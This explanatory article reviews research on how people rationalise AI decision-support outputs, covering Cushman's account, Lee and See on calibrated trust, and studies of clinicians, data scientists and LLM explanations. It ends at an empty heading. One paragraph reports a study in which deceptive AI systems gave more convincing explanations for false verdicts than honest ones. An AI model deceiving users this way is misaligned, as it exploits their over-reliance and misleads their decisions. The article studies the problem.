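# How people rationalise AI outputs when making decisions, and why this makes trust hard to calibrate

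## What rationalisation and calibrated trust mean

People now use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to help them make many kinds of decision. A system analyses a scan, a loan application or a student's record and produces a prediction or recommendation, and a person then makes the final decision. Researchers call this decision support. The person has to interpret the output, reconcile it with what they already know and decide whether to act on it. Often they also have to explain the decision to somebody else. In the process, they may come to trust the system more, or less, than its accuracy warrants.

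Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, asked online participants to imagine that they worked in a university's student support office. Each participant judged whether 15 students were on track to graduate or should get extra support. For example, a participant might see a table with a second-year student's grades, exams passed, family background and any tuition debt. Next to the table, an AI system predicts "dropout" and highlights the three entries that best fit the prediction.

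The experiment recorded decisions but not reasons, so the rest of this example is hypothetical. Suppose the worker at first thinks the grades are passable. After seeing the prediction, the worker looks again at the highlighted tuition debt and takes it as a sign of trouble rather than a late payment. The worker agrees with the system, assigns support, and cites the debt when a colleague asks why.

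That answer may be accurate, but the decision-maker may also have relied on the prediction alone and thought of the debt afterwards as a respectable reason. The record of the decision would look the same either way.

### Two senses of rationalisation

The word "rationalisation" could describe either version of this story, because writers use it in two ways.

Humr, Canan and Demir (2025), in *A Quantum Probability Approach to Improving Human–AI Decision Making*, write that AI decision support entails "the rationalization of AI outputs by humans". They do not define the phrase. But they worry about mismatches between the way an AI system reaches a result and the way a person does, so they seem to mean the work of reconciling the two. One of their examples is a story from the book *The Cyber Effect*, about a woman called Lisa who finds a tick on her body after a hike and spends the night searching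 the web for Lyme disease. Her eyes turn red. Hours in front of a screen in the dark could explain that, but she reads it as a symptom, and in the morning she goes to an urgent care clinic, where a doctor tells her that she does not have the disease. Lisa fitted the search results together with what she saw in the mirror, and she did so before she decided anything. (Humr and colleagues go on to model this kind of wavering with the mathematics of quantum probability.)

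In psychology, rationalisation has a narrower and less flattering meaning. Cushman (2020), in *Rationalization is rational*, describes a person who acts first and then concocts the beliefs and desires that would have made the act rational. In ordinary rational action, the beliefs and desires come first. For example, a man shoots somebody because he believes that person threatens his life and he wants to live. When he rationalises, he shoots and then concludes from having done so that the other person was a threat.

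People often come to believe such stories themselves. Cushman cites a 2010 experiment by Sharot and colleagues, who tricked participants into thinking they had made a subliminal choice between two holiday destinations, such as Greece and Thailand. Those who thought they had chosen Greece came to like Greece more. They had made no choice, so an earlier preference cannot explain the result.

If the worker in the support office weighed the debt and then decided, the worker rationalised the output in Humr and colleagues' sense. Going along with the prediction and finding the debt later would be rationalisation in the psychologists' sense. Timing does not always separate the two neatly, though. *Antecedent rationalization* (2020), a reply to Cushman, points out that people who feel an urge to do something non-rational are good at adopting convenient half-beliefs before they act. A tired worker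 who wants to click "agree" may start looking for supporting evidence before formally deciding.

Rationalisation, in the broad sense, means fitting an AI output into one's own reasoning by interpreting it, justifying it or explaining it away. Psychologists study a narrower process, after-the-fact justification, in which a person constructs reasons after making a judgement.

### Why a rationalised decision can still be right

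Rationalisation in the broad sense is unavoidable, because nobody can use a prediction without interpreting it. Lisa's doctor also had to fit her symptoms together with test results, and got the answer right. The prediction may even have helped the support worker by drawing attention to a debt that mattered.

After-the-fact justification looks harder to defend, and Cushman's article is the best-known attempt to defend it. Cushman notes that reasoning is only one influence on what people do. Instincts, habits and social norms also shape behaviour, without working through beliefs and desires. Evolution, experience and culture have shaped these influences, so they tend to push people towards useful actions. An action can therefore carry information that the person has never put into words. By asking what beliefs would have made the action sensible, and then adopting those beliefs, the person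 gains some of that information and can use it in later reasoning.

Cushman gives the example of a Fijian taboo that forbids pregnant and nursing women to eat certain seafood. Most of the forbidden species are toxic and especially dangerous to fetuses and infants. The women have no precise knowledge of this, and most simply follow the norm. A mother might explain her own avoidance by concluding that the fish must be dangerous, which Cushman calls a "useful fiction". She was actually following the taboo, but her conclusion about the fish is correct, and it lets her work out that she should not feed it to the baby either.

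What stops people from inventing nonsense? Cushman's answer is that the process roughly follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence:

P(belief | action) ∝ P(action | belief) × P(belief)

An action supports a belief if the belief was already plausible and would have made the action likely. Someone who instinctively recoils from a snake could explain the reaction by supposing that snakes bite or that snakes shoot crossbows. Either belief would account for the recoil, but only the first was already plausible.

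Cushman holds that rationalisation is useful on average but will sometimes fail. It is also useful only when the influence behind the action was itself good. If people acted only from sound reasoning or plain error, rationalisation would have nothing useful to extract, and it would copy errors from their actions into their beliefs.

The second limit matters most for AI advice, which is not Cushman's subject. A support worker who has used a system for years and seen its warnings come true may accept them out of habit, and that habit reflects the system's track record. When this worker agrees without thinking and then decides that the student is in trouble, the conclusion is probably correct, although the particular reason (the debt) may not be. Another worker may habitually agree because the queue is long and agreeing takes one click. That habit isn't based on the system's accuracy, so finding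 a reason afterwards makes this worker more confident without improving the decision. An observer would find it very hard to tell the two workers apart.

Other researchers dispute Cushman's argument even within its original scope. *Hard domains, biased rationalizations, and unanswered empirical questions* (2020) argues that he overreaches in claiming that rationalisation is mostly right on average, and that its benefits depend on the domain and are unlikely to appear in many important applications. Stafford, in *Evidence for the rationalisation phenomenon is exaggerated*, doubts the evidence for the phenomenon itself. In a commentary printed with Cushman's article, Eddie Harmon-Jones and Cindy Harmon-Jones agree that rationalisation can be useful, but they argue that this is because it reduces inner conflict and lets people commit to a course of action, whether or not the beliefs they adopt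 are true. If they are right, a justification can help the decision-maker without providing any information about the student.

The safest conclusion is that a reason somebody constructs after a decision is weak evidence of what caused it, and does not by itself show that the decision was wrong. Finding out whether it was wrong requires comparing decisions with outcomes.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

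"Trust", like "rationalisation", causes confusion because researchers use it to mean different things. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviewed research on how people work with automated systems and found that some researchers defined trust as an expectation, others as a willingness to be vulnerable, and others as the resulting behaviour. Lee and See defined it as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose.

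Reliance, by contrast, is the behaviour of acting on the output, whatever the person feels about it. Trust makes reliance more likely but does not guarantee it, since an operator may trust an automatic controller and still have no time to switch it on. Workload and self-confidence also affect reliance. Trustworthiness is a property of the system rather than the person, and Lee and See equate it with the automation's capabilities.

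Measurements support the distinction between trust and reliance. Spillner and colleagues gave participants a trust questionnaire and counted how often they agreed with the AI. The correlation between the two was 0.25, so reported trust accounted for only about 6% of the variation in agreement. Participants who knew less about the subject reported lower trust but agreed with the AI about as often as the rest. However, agreement is an imperfect measure of reliance, because a person may have reached the same answer alone.

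Lee and See report a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman that used a questionnaire to measure complacency towards automation. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, people who scored high on the questionnaire detected 53.4% of its failures, while low scorers detected 18.7%. A general readiness to trust machines therefore seems to be a poor predictor of who will miss their errors.

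Lee and See define calibrated trust as trust that matches a system's capabilities. They call trust that exceeds those capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. Their example of overtrust is the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Their example of distrust is operators in some paper mills, who rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

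Lee and See add two requirements beyond a match on average. Resolution is the degree to which trust rises and falls with capability. Somebody who trusts a system that is right 95% of the time only slightly more than one that is right 60% of the time has poor resolution. Specificity means trusting particular functions of the system at particular times, rather than the whole system all the time. The support worker needs a lot of specificity, because a system may do well with students whose grades have collapsed and badly with students who have good grades and family problems. An overall accuracy figure would not show the difference. Calibrated trust in an AI adviser therefore has to match its reliability both overall and from case to case.

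Over-reliance is accepting wrong outputs, and under-reliance is rejecting correct ones. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* describes automation bias as deferring to a system even when contradictory evidence is available. By that definition, automation bias is narrower than over-reliance. A worker who accepts a wrong prediction about a student whose record contains no warning sign has over-relied on the system without ignoring any contradictory evidence.

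### A worked example

Suppose an AI system answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 70 right. A person accepts or rejects each answer. Because there are only two possible answers, rejecting a wrong one means giving the right one.

| | Person accepts | Person rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is right | 63 (final answer right) | 7 (final answer wrong) | 70 |
| AI is wrong | 24 (final answer wrong) | 6 (final answer right) | 30 |

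Under-reliance is 7 out of 70, or 10%, and over-reliance is 24 out of 30, or 80%. The pair gets 63 + 6 = 69 answers right, one fewer than the AI alone, because the person caught six errors but rejected seven correct answers. With yes-or-no questions, the pair can beat the AI only if the person rejects more wrong outputs than right ones.

This person accepts 87 outputs from a system that is right 70 times, but being equally more sceptical of every output would make the results worse. If the person accepted 70 outputs at random, they would on average accept 49 of the right ones and reject 9 of the wrong ones, and the pair would score 58. If they accepted exactly the 70 right outputs, the pair would score 100. The acceptance rate matches the system's accuracy in both cases.

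Something like this happened in the experiment by Spillner and colleagues, who fixed the AI's answers in advance so that it was right for 11 of the 15 students, or 73%. Participants agreed with it 73% of the time, which looks like excellent calibration. Their final accuracy was also 73%. Those averages imply that participants accepted roughly 82% of the right predictions and 51% of the wrong ones, so the errors they caught and the correct answers they rejected cancelled out. The advice was still of some use, since participants who first answered without it were right only 67% of the time at that stage. A real system might also give people more evidence for judging its answers, because its mistakes can follow a pattern, whereas the explanations in this experiment could not reveal any systematic weakness.

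Whether a pair ends up nearer 58 or 100 depends on how the person handles each output. The person interprets the output, then accepts it or discounts it (gives it less weight than its accuracy warrants). If asked, they state a reason, which they sometimes have ready before they decide. Their trust in the system may then change, and they bring the changed trust to the next case. Ideally, people would adjust their trust after learning how earlier cases turned out. But Spillner and colleagues did not tell participants after each case whether they had been right, and support workers may wait years to see who graduates. In the meantime, people can still notice how often the system agrees with them. Spillner and colleagues suspect that participants who knew more about the subject reported more trust because the AI seemed to confirm their own reasoning.

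## How people make sense of an output they cannot inspect

The system in the student support example highlights three entries from the student's record next to its prediction. Many systems provide less. A doctor may see only a risk score or a recommended treatment, and even with a highlighted image, the doctor has to work out why the marked area matters. The calculation may draw on thousands of past cases, and nobody can read through it as they would a colleague's notes. People who have to act on the output usually fill in the reasons themselves.

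### Filling in the missing reasons

Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, recorded a doctor trying to make sense of an AI system's output for a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own tissues. Sepsis often lowers blood pressure, which doctors treat with intravenous fluids and drugs called vasopressors. The system indicated that stopping both would lead to the best outcome. The doctor was surprised and confused, but then thought of propofol, a sedative that patients on ventilators often receive and that can lower blood pressure by itself. If propofol was causing the low blood pressure, the sepsis might be mild, and stopping treatment would make sense. The doctor decided to give some fluids anyway, and to stop if the patient seemed to be improving on her own.

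The output did not mention propofol. The system had found past patients with similar records and compared how often they needed vasopressors 12 hours later under different treatments. The doctor suggested the drug as the reason, and may have been right. But doctors may stop treatment when patients are already recovering, and that alone could make stopping look beneficial in the records.

The doctor looked for something about the patient that would explain the output, then checked whether that explanation fitted what doctors know about sedatives. The explanation was plausible, which made the output easier to believe. This resembles the backwards reasoning that Cushman describes, except that the doctor started from a machine's output instead of an action.

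Treating plausibility as evidence of accuracy is reasonable up to a point. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an output is right, once somebody has found a plausible story for it, is:

P(right | story) = P(story | right) × P(right) / P(story)

In the worked example above, the person accepted 63 of the AI's 70 right answers and 24 of its 30 wrong ones. Suppose they accepted every answer for which they could find a plausible story and rejected the rest. Of the 87 answers with a story, 63 (72%) were right, which is only slightly better than the 70% for all the AI's answers. If the person had found stories for only 6 of the wrong answers, 63 of 69 (91%) would have been right. So plausibility is good evidence only if it is hard to find a plausible story for a wrong answer.

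### How easily people find a story for a wrong output

*Interpreting Interpretability*, a 2020 paper by Kaur, Nori and colleagues, gave an early warning based on a study of people who build AI systems for a living. The researchers gave 11 data scientists a model that used US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Each also got an interpretability tool, which is software that charts how much each input, such as age or education, contributes to a prediction. The researchers had planted faults in the data, such as replacing the age of a tenth of the high earners with 38, which made the predictions spike at that age.

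People can easily think of an innocent explanation for the spike, such as promotions that tend to come in the late thirties. Only four of the 11 data scientists identified the fault, and only one noticed that the data listed the same kind of employer under three names ("Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt").

These counts are weak evidence of rationalisation, because participants may have missed the faults rather than explained them away. Better evidence is that participants leaned towards deploying the model even after noticing something suspicious about it. They did so even when Kaur and colleagues showed them deliberately nonsensical explanations, although more experienced data scientists did this less. Few participants could accurately describe what the charts showed. Some of their confidence seems to have come simply from having charts and knowing that the tools were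 publicly available.

Later work suggests that interpretability tools can make understanding worse. *Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) reports a controlled experiment with 119 machine learning practitioners. When practitioners had the tools, they spent about a fifth as much time on the task and were 17% less accurate about the data and the model. The researchers attribute this to bounded rationality, the idea that people with limited time and attention settle for an answer that seems good enough. When a chart suggests a plausible explanation, they have a reason to stop looking.

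Medical staff make similar mistakes. In *Explainable recommendations and calibrated trust*, Naiseh, Cemiloglu and colleagues (2020) watched 16 doctors and pharmacists use a mock-up of an AI tool that recommended whether to confirm or reject a prescription. Each participant worked through ten invented cases while thinking aloud. Every recommendation came with an explanation, and half of the recommendations were wrong. Participants applied the explanation properly in only 46% of the 160 decisions and skipped or misapplied it in the rest.

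Some people skipped explanations because they found them too long, too obvious or too far removed from their work, or because they wanted to get on with the task. They then had to judge the recommendation using reasons they came up with themselves.

Participants misapplied explanations in several ways. Some searched the explanation for whatever supported their first hunch, which Naiseh and colleagues call confirmatory search. One pharmacist who was shown similar past cases said they would look for ones they had already seen in their own work. Others thought they understood the AI after reading a couple of explanations, but could not answer the researchers' follow-up questions. Misreading an explanation can also reduce trust. One pharmacist saw that the tool gave a lot of weight to blood tests and concluded that it was biased.

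An experiment about the Eurovision Song Contest shows most clearly that a plausible story can be found for almost any output. In *My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe et al., 2023), 80 people judged whether each of ten old entries had finished first or last, after reading the lyrics and hearing 20 seconds of the song. They then saw the predictions of a supposed AI system, which was right only half of the time, and could change their answers. Half of the participants also saw an explanation for each prediction.

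The explanations were bogus, because for every song the researchers had a language model write one explanation of why it would win and another of why it would lose, each built around a randomly chosen line of the lyrics. Of the 23 participants who commented on the explanations' plausibility, 16 called them at least somewhat plausible and only two called them implausible. Some of the 16 added that the AI had too little information to go on or that its explanations contradicted each other. The researchers had told participants that the AI used only the artist's name, country and lyrics, but nobody pointed out that some explanations praised the singer's delivery.

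People who saw the bogus explanations reported somewhat more trust in the AI than people who saw no explanations, with median scores of -0.22 and -0.55 on a scale from -2 to 2. But fewer of them switched to the AI's answer at least once (seven of 40, compared with ten of 40).

These differences are fragile. Only 31 people completed the trust questionnaire, and the difference in switching amounts to three people. On average, both groups switched in 8% of the cases where the AI disagreed with them. The group with explanations had also done better before seeing any predictions (70% right against 63%), so it had less reason to switch. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that people find baseless explanations plausible than that these explanations change what people do.

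### Confirmation and acceptance in intensive care

The propofol story comes from a study of specialists, who had more at stake than the participants in the song contest and, unlike them, had special training. Sivaraman and colleagues wanted to trace how individual pieces of AI information enter a doctor's reasoning. They first joined six intensive-care teams on morning rounds to see how the teams made decisions about sepsis without the AI. They then asked 25 physicians in advanced training to think aloud as they worked through the records of four complicated patients.

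Each physician had AI support for three of the four patients, in a different form each time. One display gave a risk score, a second listed what earlier clinicians had done for similar patients, and a third recommended a treatment. The researchers coded each hypothesis, doubt and plan in the transcripts, noting where the AI had clearly influenced it.

Physicians agreed with the AI in two ways, confirmation and acceptance. In confirmation, the physician already has an assessment or a plan, and the AI matches it. For example, one physician who was inclined not to give fluids was reassured to see that most clinicians had made the same choice. In acceptance, the physician has no plan yet and adopts the AI's. Confirmation was more common.

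A log of decisions would record agreement both when a physician adopts the AI's plan and when the AI confirms a plan the physician already had, but the risks differ when the AI is wrong. A physician who adopts a wrong plan makes an error that the AI introduced. If the AI confirms a wrong plan, the physician had already made the error and now has less reason to look for it.

Even acceptance mostly happened where the AI's plan was unsurprising. All six physicians who saw the treatment recommendation for Richard, a man in his seventies, accepted its advice to wean him off his second vasopressor. But this also fitted what most of the other physicians thought about him. (The clinicians who had actually treated Richard kept him on several vasopressors, and the study cannot show who was right.)

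Physicians rarely accepted advice that went against their first assessment. When they did, something surprising in the output had led them to reassess the patient, and they had come up with new justifications for the AI's plan. They often rejected predictions they were, in the researchers' words, "unable to rationalize". So a surprising output seems to have been much more likely to change a decision if the physician could find a way to justify it.

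In many other cases, physicians agreed with the AI after the fact but denied that it had influenced them at all. Sivaraman and colleagues did not count these cases as confirmation. The physicians may well have been right, since someone with a settled plan might gain nothing from hearing it repeated. But the agreement may also have made them a little more confident without their noticing, and researchers cannot tell which happened from a recording of someone thinking aloud.

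Comparing physicians who saw an AI display with those who did not gives better evidence of influence. Every AI display for Richard mentioned diuretics, drugs that remove excess fluid. Of the 19 physicians who saw one of these displays, 12 considered giving diuretics, and nine of those 12 gave them. The six physicians without AI support had the same patient record, but only one of them considered diuretics. One physician admitted that they might not have thought of diuretics without the display, then justified the choice by citing Richard's fluid balance and worsening breathing. The display brought the option to mind, and the physician then found reasons for it in the record.

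This may have been good medical practice. Sivaraman and colleagues did not measure whether the AI improved decisions, and only five or six physicians saw each combination of patient and display.

### Asking the AI after deciding

The physicians in the intensive-care study could look at the AI display whenever they liked. In everyday work, some clinicians deliberately look at the AI's output last. Partridge, Gillespie and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, interviewed 30 clinicians who look for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer: 17 dermatologists, six general practitioners and seven melanographers, technicians who photograph patients' skin and pick out suspicious spots. Most worked in Australia or New Zealand, and 25 had used AI tools for melanoma in research or in the clinic.

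Many of them said they consulted the AI after making up their minds, even when they felt confident. One melanographer said that after making her decision, "I pop the AI on and then it's a nice confirmation". She said the AI might catch something she had missed, but that this shouldn't happen if she had done the first part properly. A dermatologist said that using AI had changed only their confidence.

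Several clinicians waited to look at the AI's answer because they worried that seeing it first would shape their own, or that they would gradually lose their skills. One general practitioner described deliberately examining every patient before running the AI analysis. Experienced melanographers had noticed new colleagues using the AI as a guide instead, which they thought was risky for people who could not yet recognise its mistakes.

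The AI served as a real second opinion only in the few cases where an experienced clinician had examined a lesion and still could not decide. Even then, one dermatologist would remove a worrying lesion that the AI called benign. That can be sensible, because missing a melanoma is much worse than removing a harmless mole.

Clinicians in other fields report something similar. *Task-Technology Fit of Artificial Intelligence-based clinical decision support systems* (Parsons, Zuiderwijk and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 21 qualitative studies of tools that analyse patient records rather than images. It found that AI most commonly affected decisions indirectly, by making clinicians more or less confident in an assessment they had already made. In two of the studies, researchers noticed confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports an existing belief. The review and the melanoma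 interviews rely heavily on what clinicians say about their own reasoning, and neither measures whether consulting the AI after making an assessment leads to more accurate diagnoses.

### When confirmation works as a second check

Clinicians who use AI in this way could reply that they are just checking their work. Pathologists often ask a colleague to review a slide, and nobody calls that a bias. If two competent readers reach the same answer separately, both should become more confident.

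When a doctor and an AI system agree, how much more confident the doctor should be depends on whether the two tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose that each gets 80 out of 100 yes-or-no cases right, and that the doctor decides before seeing the AI's answer.

| When the doctor is wrong, how often is the AI wrong too? | Cases in which they agree | Chance that they are right when they agree |
|---|---|---|
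| 20% (independent errors) | 68 | 94% |
| 50% | 80 | 88% |
| 100% (identical errors) | 100 | 80% |

If the AI's errors are independent of the doctor's, agreement raises the chance that the doctor is right from 80% to 94%. If the AI makes exactly the same mistakes as the doctor, agreement leaves that chance at 80%. Real systems probably fall somewhere in between, because an AI trained on doctors' past diagnoses may have learned some of their errors, and a blurred image can mislead both.

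The doctor also has to take disagreement seriously. With independent errors, the doctor and the AI disagree in 32 cases, and each is right in half of them. The doctor should therefore be only 50% sure in those cases and look again. A doctor who gains confidence from agreement but ignores disagreement will become more confident without becoming more accurate. This doctor will make the same decisions as before and still get 80 cases right, but will be 94% sure in 68 cases and 80% sure in the other 32, an average of about 90%.

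Parsons and colleagues found that some clinicians who disagreed with an AI responded by consulting colleagues, ordering tests or examining the patient. In the intensive-care study, one display flagged that a patient called Deborah had a history of heart valve disease, which could be a reason to limit her fluids. Her notes also said that a recent heart scan had found no such disease. Four of the five physicians who saw the flag spent extra time looking for other signs of how well her heart was working. They decided that the old problem had resolved and that she could tolerate more fluids. The odd output prompted the physicians to return to the patient's record, so their explanation had to fit more evidence.

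There is also evidence that shared errors are a practical problem. In their review of earlier work, Spillner and colleagues describe an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which showing people the AI's confidence helped them calibrate their trust but did not improve their decisions. The people and the AI made mistakes on the same cases.

In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) use the term "false confirmation" for cases in which a wrong AI output reinforces a wrong human judgement. They take it from a study by Rosenbacke, in which medical professionals used AI to assess the risk of recurring ear infections. Almost none of the physicians changed a wrong diagnosis after the AI had confirmed it, since agreement gave them no reason to. These cases made up two-thirds of all the errors in the study, and checking with the AI could not have caught any of them.

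Rosbach and colleagues looked for the same effect in 28 pathology experts, who estimated what percentage of cells in 20 tissue images were tumour cells. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI estimate. When the AI's estimate was close to an expert's earlier mistake, the expert's final answer tended to be closer to the AI's. The AI may not explain all of this link, because an expert who repeated the first estimate would also end up near an AI estimate that resembled it. The experiment had no group that repeated the task without AI to check for this. Time pressure made the experts rely more on the AI overall, but it weakened the link with earlier mistakes, which surprised the researchers.

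People may also prefer AI systems that are less useful for checking their work. Rosbach and colleagues cite a study in which people agreed more with an AI that made human-like errors than with an equally accurate AI that made different ones. Some of the melanoma clinicians complained that AI looks at an image instead of a patient and makes mistakes that an expert would not. These mistakes make the AI harder to trust, but a system whose errors differ from the clinician's is also more likely to be right when the clinician is wrong.

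## How the AI's explanation becomes the person's reason

The doctor who thought of propofol had to find a reason for the AI's output without help. Many newer systems supply a reason with the output. They use large language models (LLMs), which learn from huge amounts of text and can write a fluent argument for almost any answer.

Suppose the worker in the student support office sees a paragraph, instead of three highlighted entries, next to the prediction. According to the paragraph, the student has passed few exams and owes tuition fees, and students in that position often leave before their third year. The worker finds nothing wrong with this and assigns support. When a colleague asks why, the worker repeats the argument almost word for word.

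The worker has skipped the step of coming up with a reason. People sometimes fail at that step, and the failure is a useful warning. The intensive-care physicians often rejected predictions that they could not justify. A person who reads a finished argument only has to find it acceptable. Reading is also easy, and people can mistake following an argument for understanding the case. Psychologists use the term "illusion of explanatory depth" for people's belief that they understand something better than they do.

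### More confidence, same accuracy

Showing people the AI's answer first and the explanation afterwards can show what the explanation adds. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in Human-AI Collaboration*, did this with 27 master's students and a set of puzzles in which the solver works out the missing panel in a grid of shapes. The students answered each puzzle alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation, which was either a few lines of text from an LLM or a heatmap marking the image regions that most affected the AI's answer. They could change their answers at each stage, and they earned money for correct ones.

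On their own, the students got 37.0% of the puzzles right, and their average confidence was 3.66 on a scale from 1 to 5. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy to 49.8% but left their confidence about the same, at 3.61. When they also saw the explanation, their confidence rose to 3.81 while their accuracy stayed about the same, at 48.8%. The explanation therefore made students slightly more confident without a measurable improvement in accuracy, though an experiment with 27 people could easily miss a modest gain.

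There is some evidence that people read explanations carefully. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which people saw an AI's predictions with LLM explanations that varied in persuasiveness. Persuasive explanations made people take longer to decide, which suggests that they were reading them. People also relied on the AI more, but their average accuracy did not improve. Their reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as their reliance on right ones.

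*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) describes a more extreme possibility called "cognitive surrender," in which people adopt an AI's output with minimal scrutiny, so that it overrides both their intuition and their deliberation. Psychologists often divide thinking into fast intuition (System 1) and slow deliberation (System 2). Shaw and Nave add System 3, artificial cognition that takes place outside the brain.

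They studied this in three experiments with 1,372 people, using an adapted version of the Cognitive Reflection Test. The original test consists of puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

Puzzles like this are useful for detecting surrender because almost anybody can check the answer. If the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20, so someone who accepts "10 cents" from an AI has probably not checked. In harder tasks, accepting an AI's wrong answer is much weaker evidence of surrender, because a person who sensibly relies on a good adviser will also accept its occasional mistakes. This makes it difficult to generalise from puzzles. Wharton Executive Education (2026) reports that Shaw and Nave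 consider System 3 as influential in today's decisions as intuition and deliberation, which is a far bigger claim than puzzle experiments can support.

Someone who surrenders in this sense does not need a reason, but if the AI has supplied one, they can repeat it when asked and will sound just like someone who checked every step.

### What the explanation leaves out

An argument can be sound and still omit the most important fact. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) tested what happens when the person knows that fact and the AI does not.

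In one study, 752 people acted as hiring managers. Each candidate had ratings from 1 to 5 for education, experience and personality fit. A formula that gave the most weight to personality fit determined who should be hired, and participants could study ten past decisions to get a sense of the formula. For each candidate, they made one decision alone and another after seeing the AI's recommendation.

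In the first 20 rounds, neither the participants nor the AI had the personality rating. In the next 20, the participants had it, and the researchers told them that the AI did not. One group saw only the AI's recommendations, while two other groups also saw its reasoning, in either a brief or an extensive version.

| Reasoning shown | Agreement with the AI, rounds 1–20 | Agreement with the AI, rounds 21–40 | Gain in accuracy from rounds 1–20 to 21–40 |
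|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2% |
| Brief | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2% |
| Extensive | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0% |

All three groups agreed with the AI less once they had information it lacked. But agreement fell less among people who could read the AI's reasoning, and their accuracy improved less. Chen and colleagues conclude that the reasoning led people to give less weight to what only they knew. The effect appeared even though participants had committed to their own answers before seeing the AI's, which is a common remedy for over-reliance.

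The accuracy figures are ambiguous because the gain is the difference between the two halves of the experiment, so anything that raises accuracy in the first half shrinks it. Chen and colleagues note that the reasoning made participants modestly more accurate when they had no extra information. Part of the smaller gain may therefore come from higher accuracy in the first half rather than lower accuracy in the second. The agreement figures for the second half do not have this problem. People with the same extra knowledge deferred to the AI about four percentage points more often when they could read its reasoning, which is a real but modest effect.

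A participant could have checked all of the AI's reasoning about education and experience and found no mistakes, but this would not have shown how much the personality rating should change the answer. The support worker would have the same difficulty if a student had just mentioned that a grandparent was about to pay off the debt. The paragraph about unpaid fees would still be accurate, but the worker would have to decide how much the news undermined it.

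### Whether people notice a bad reason

Mistakes in the reasoning itself should be easier to spot. *Seeing the Reasoning* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 68 people. Each person saw an LLM's answers to six factual questions, such as whether Miami is on the American West Coast. Each answer came with a step-by-step rationale, and half of the rationales contained a planted error. In the Miami example, the AI correctly answered no, but the flawed rationale placed the city in California before concluding that it was on the Atlantic. Some rationales also ended with a sentence expressing confidence or doubt, such as "I feel very certain about how I think about this question."

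People accepted 94% of answers with a sound rationale and 86% of those with a flawed one. The rationale's closing sentence made at least as much difference. People accepted 96% of answers when that sentence expressed confidence, 84% when it expressed doubt and 91% when there was no such sentence. The researchers had added these sentences to sound and flawed rationales alike, so the sentences carried no information about the quality of the reasoning.

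It is harder to say whether anybody made a mistake. A person who accepted the answer about Miami despite the nonsense about California was right to do so. Some participants said a mismatch between the reasoning and the answer made them wary, which seems reasonable, since a system that puts Miami in California may get the next question wrong. Every participant could see a rationale, so the experiment cannot show how many answers people would have accepted without one.

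*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), an earlier study, examined the more dangerous case in which an AI gives a convincing argument for a false conclusion. In the study, 1,192 people assessed information with help from an AI system that was sometimes honest and sometimes deceptive, making an average of 20 judgements each. Deceptive verdicts persuaded people more when they came with explanations, and the deceptive explanations were more persuasive than the honest ones.

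That experiment dealt with systems that deliberately argue for falsehoods. Most people who use AI for decision support face systems that are just wrong some of the time, and more recent work studies this situation. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) starts from the fact that LLMs cannot guarantee correct solutions, so users must decide whether to trust an answer, with help from reasoning traces, the text a model produces before its answer. The experiment on persuasive explanations described above also studied this situation. It found a milder problem than the 2024 experiment, because its explanations increased reliance on right and wrong predictions alike.

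### How an explanation could help and mislead at once

Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, suggest why an explanation might help people spot an AI's errors and still make them more likely to follow its errors overall. They asked 200 people to judge, with an AI's help, whether each of 12 used cars was worth more or less than $15,000. About half also saw how much each feature of the car had contributed to the AI's estimate. The researchers had altered the data so that the AI was right only half the time.

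The researchers were especially interested in cases where a participant gave up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one. After the 12 cars, participants rated how transparent and competent the AI seemed, and how responsible it was for the outcome. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate how these ratings related to the mistakes.

Among people who gave the AI similar ratings for competence and responsibility, those who found it more transparent made fewer of these mistakes (a coefficient of −0.255). However, people who found the AI transparent also tended to see it as competent and to hold it responsible for the outcome, and both views went with more mistakes (+0.428). Adding the two gives the total:

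−0.255 + 0.428 = +0.173

On balance, then, people who thought they could see how the AI worked were more likely to follow it into error.

This is plausible, but the experiment supports it only weakly. Matschak and colleagues randomly assigned the explanations but only measured participants' perceptions of the AI, so participants who liked the AI may have rated it highly on everything. The ratings also came after the decisions, so some participants may have concluded that the AI was competent because they had followed it, which would be after-the-fact justification of the kind Cushman describes.

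In the fairest comparison, between people who saw explanations and people who did not, the correlation between seeing explanations and being misled was 0.105. With 200 participants, a correlation that small could easily be due to chance (p is about 0.14). Across both groups, the average participant gave up about one right answer and corrected only 0.6 wrong ones, so this AI's advice did slightly more harm than good.

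### Evaluators screening real proposals

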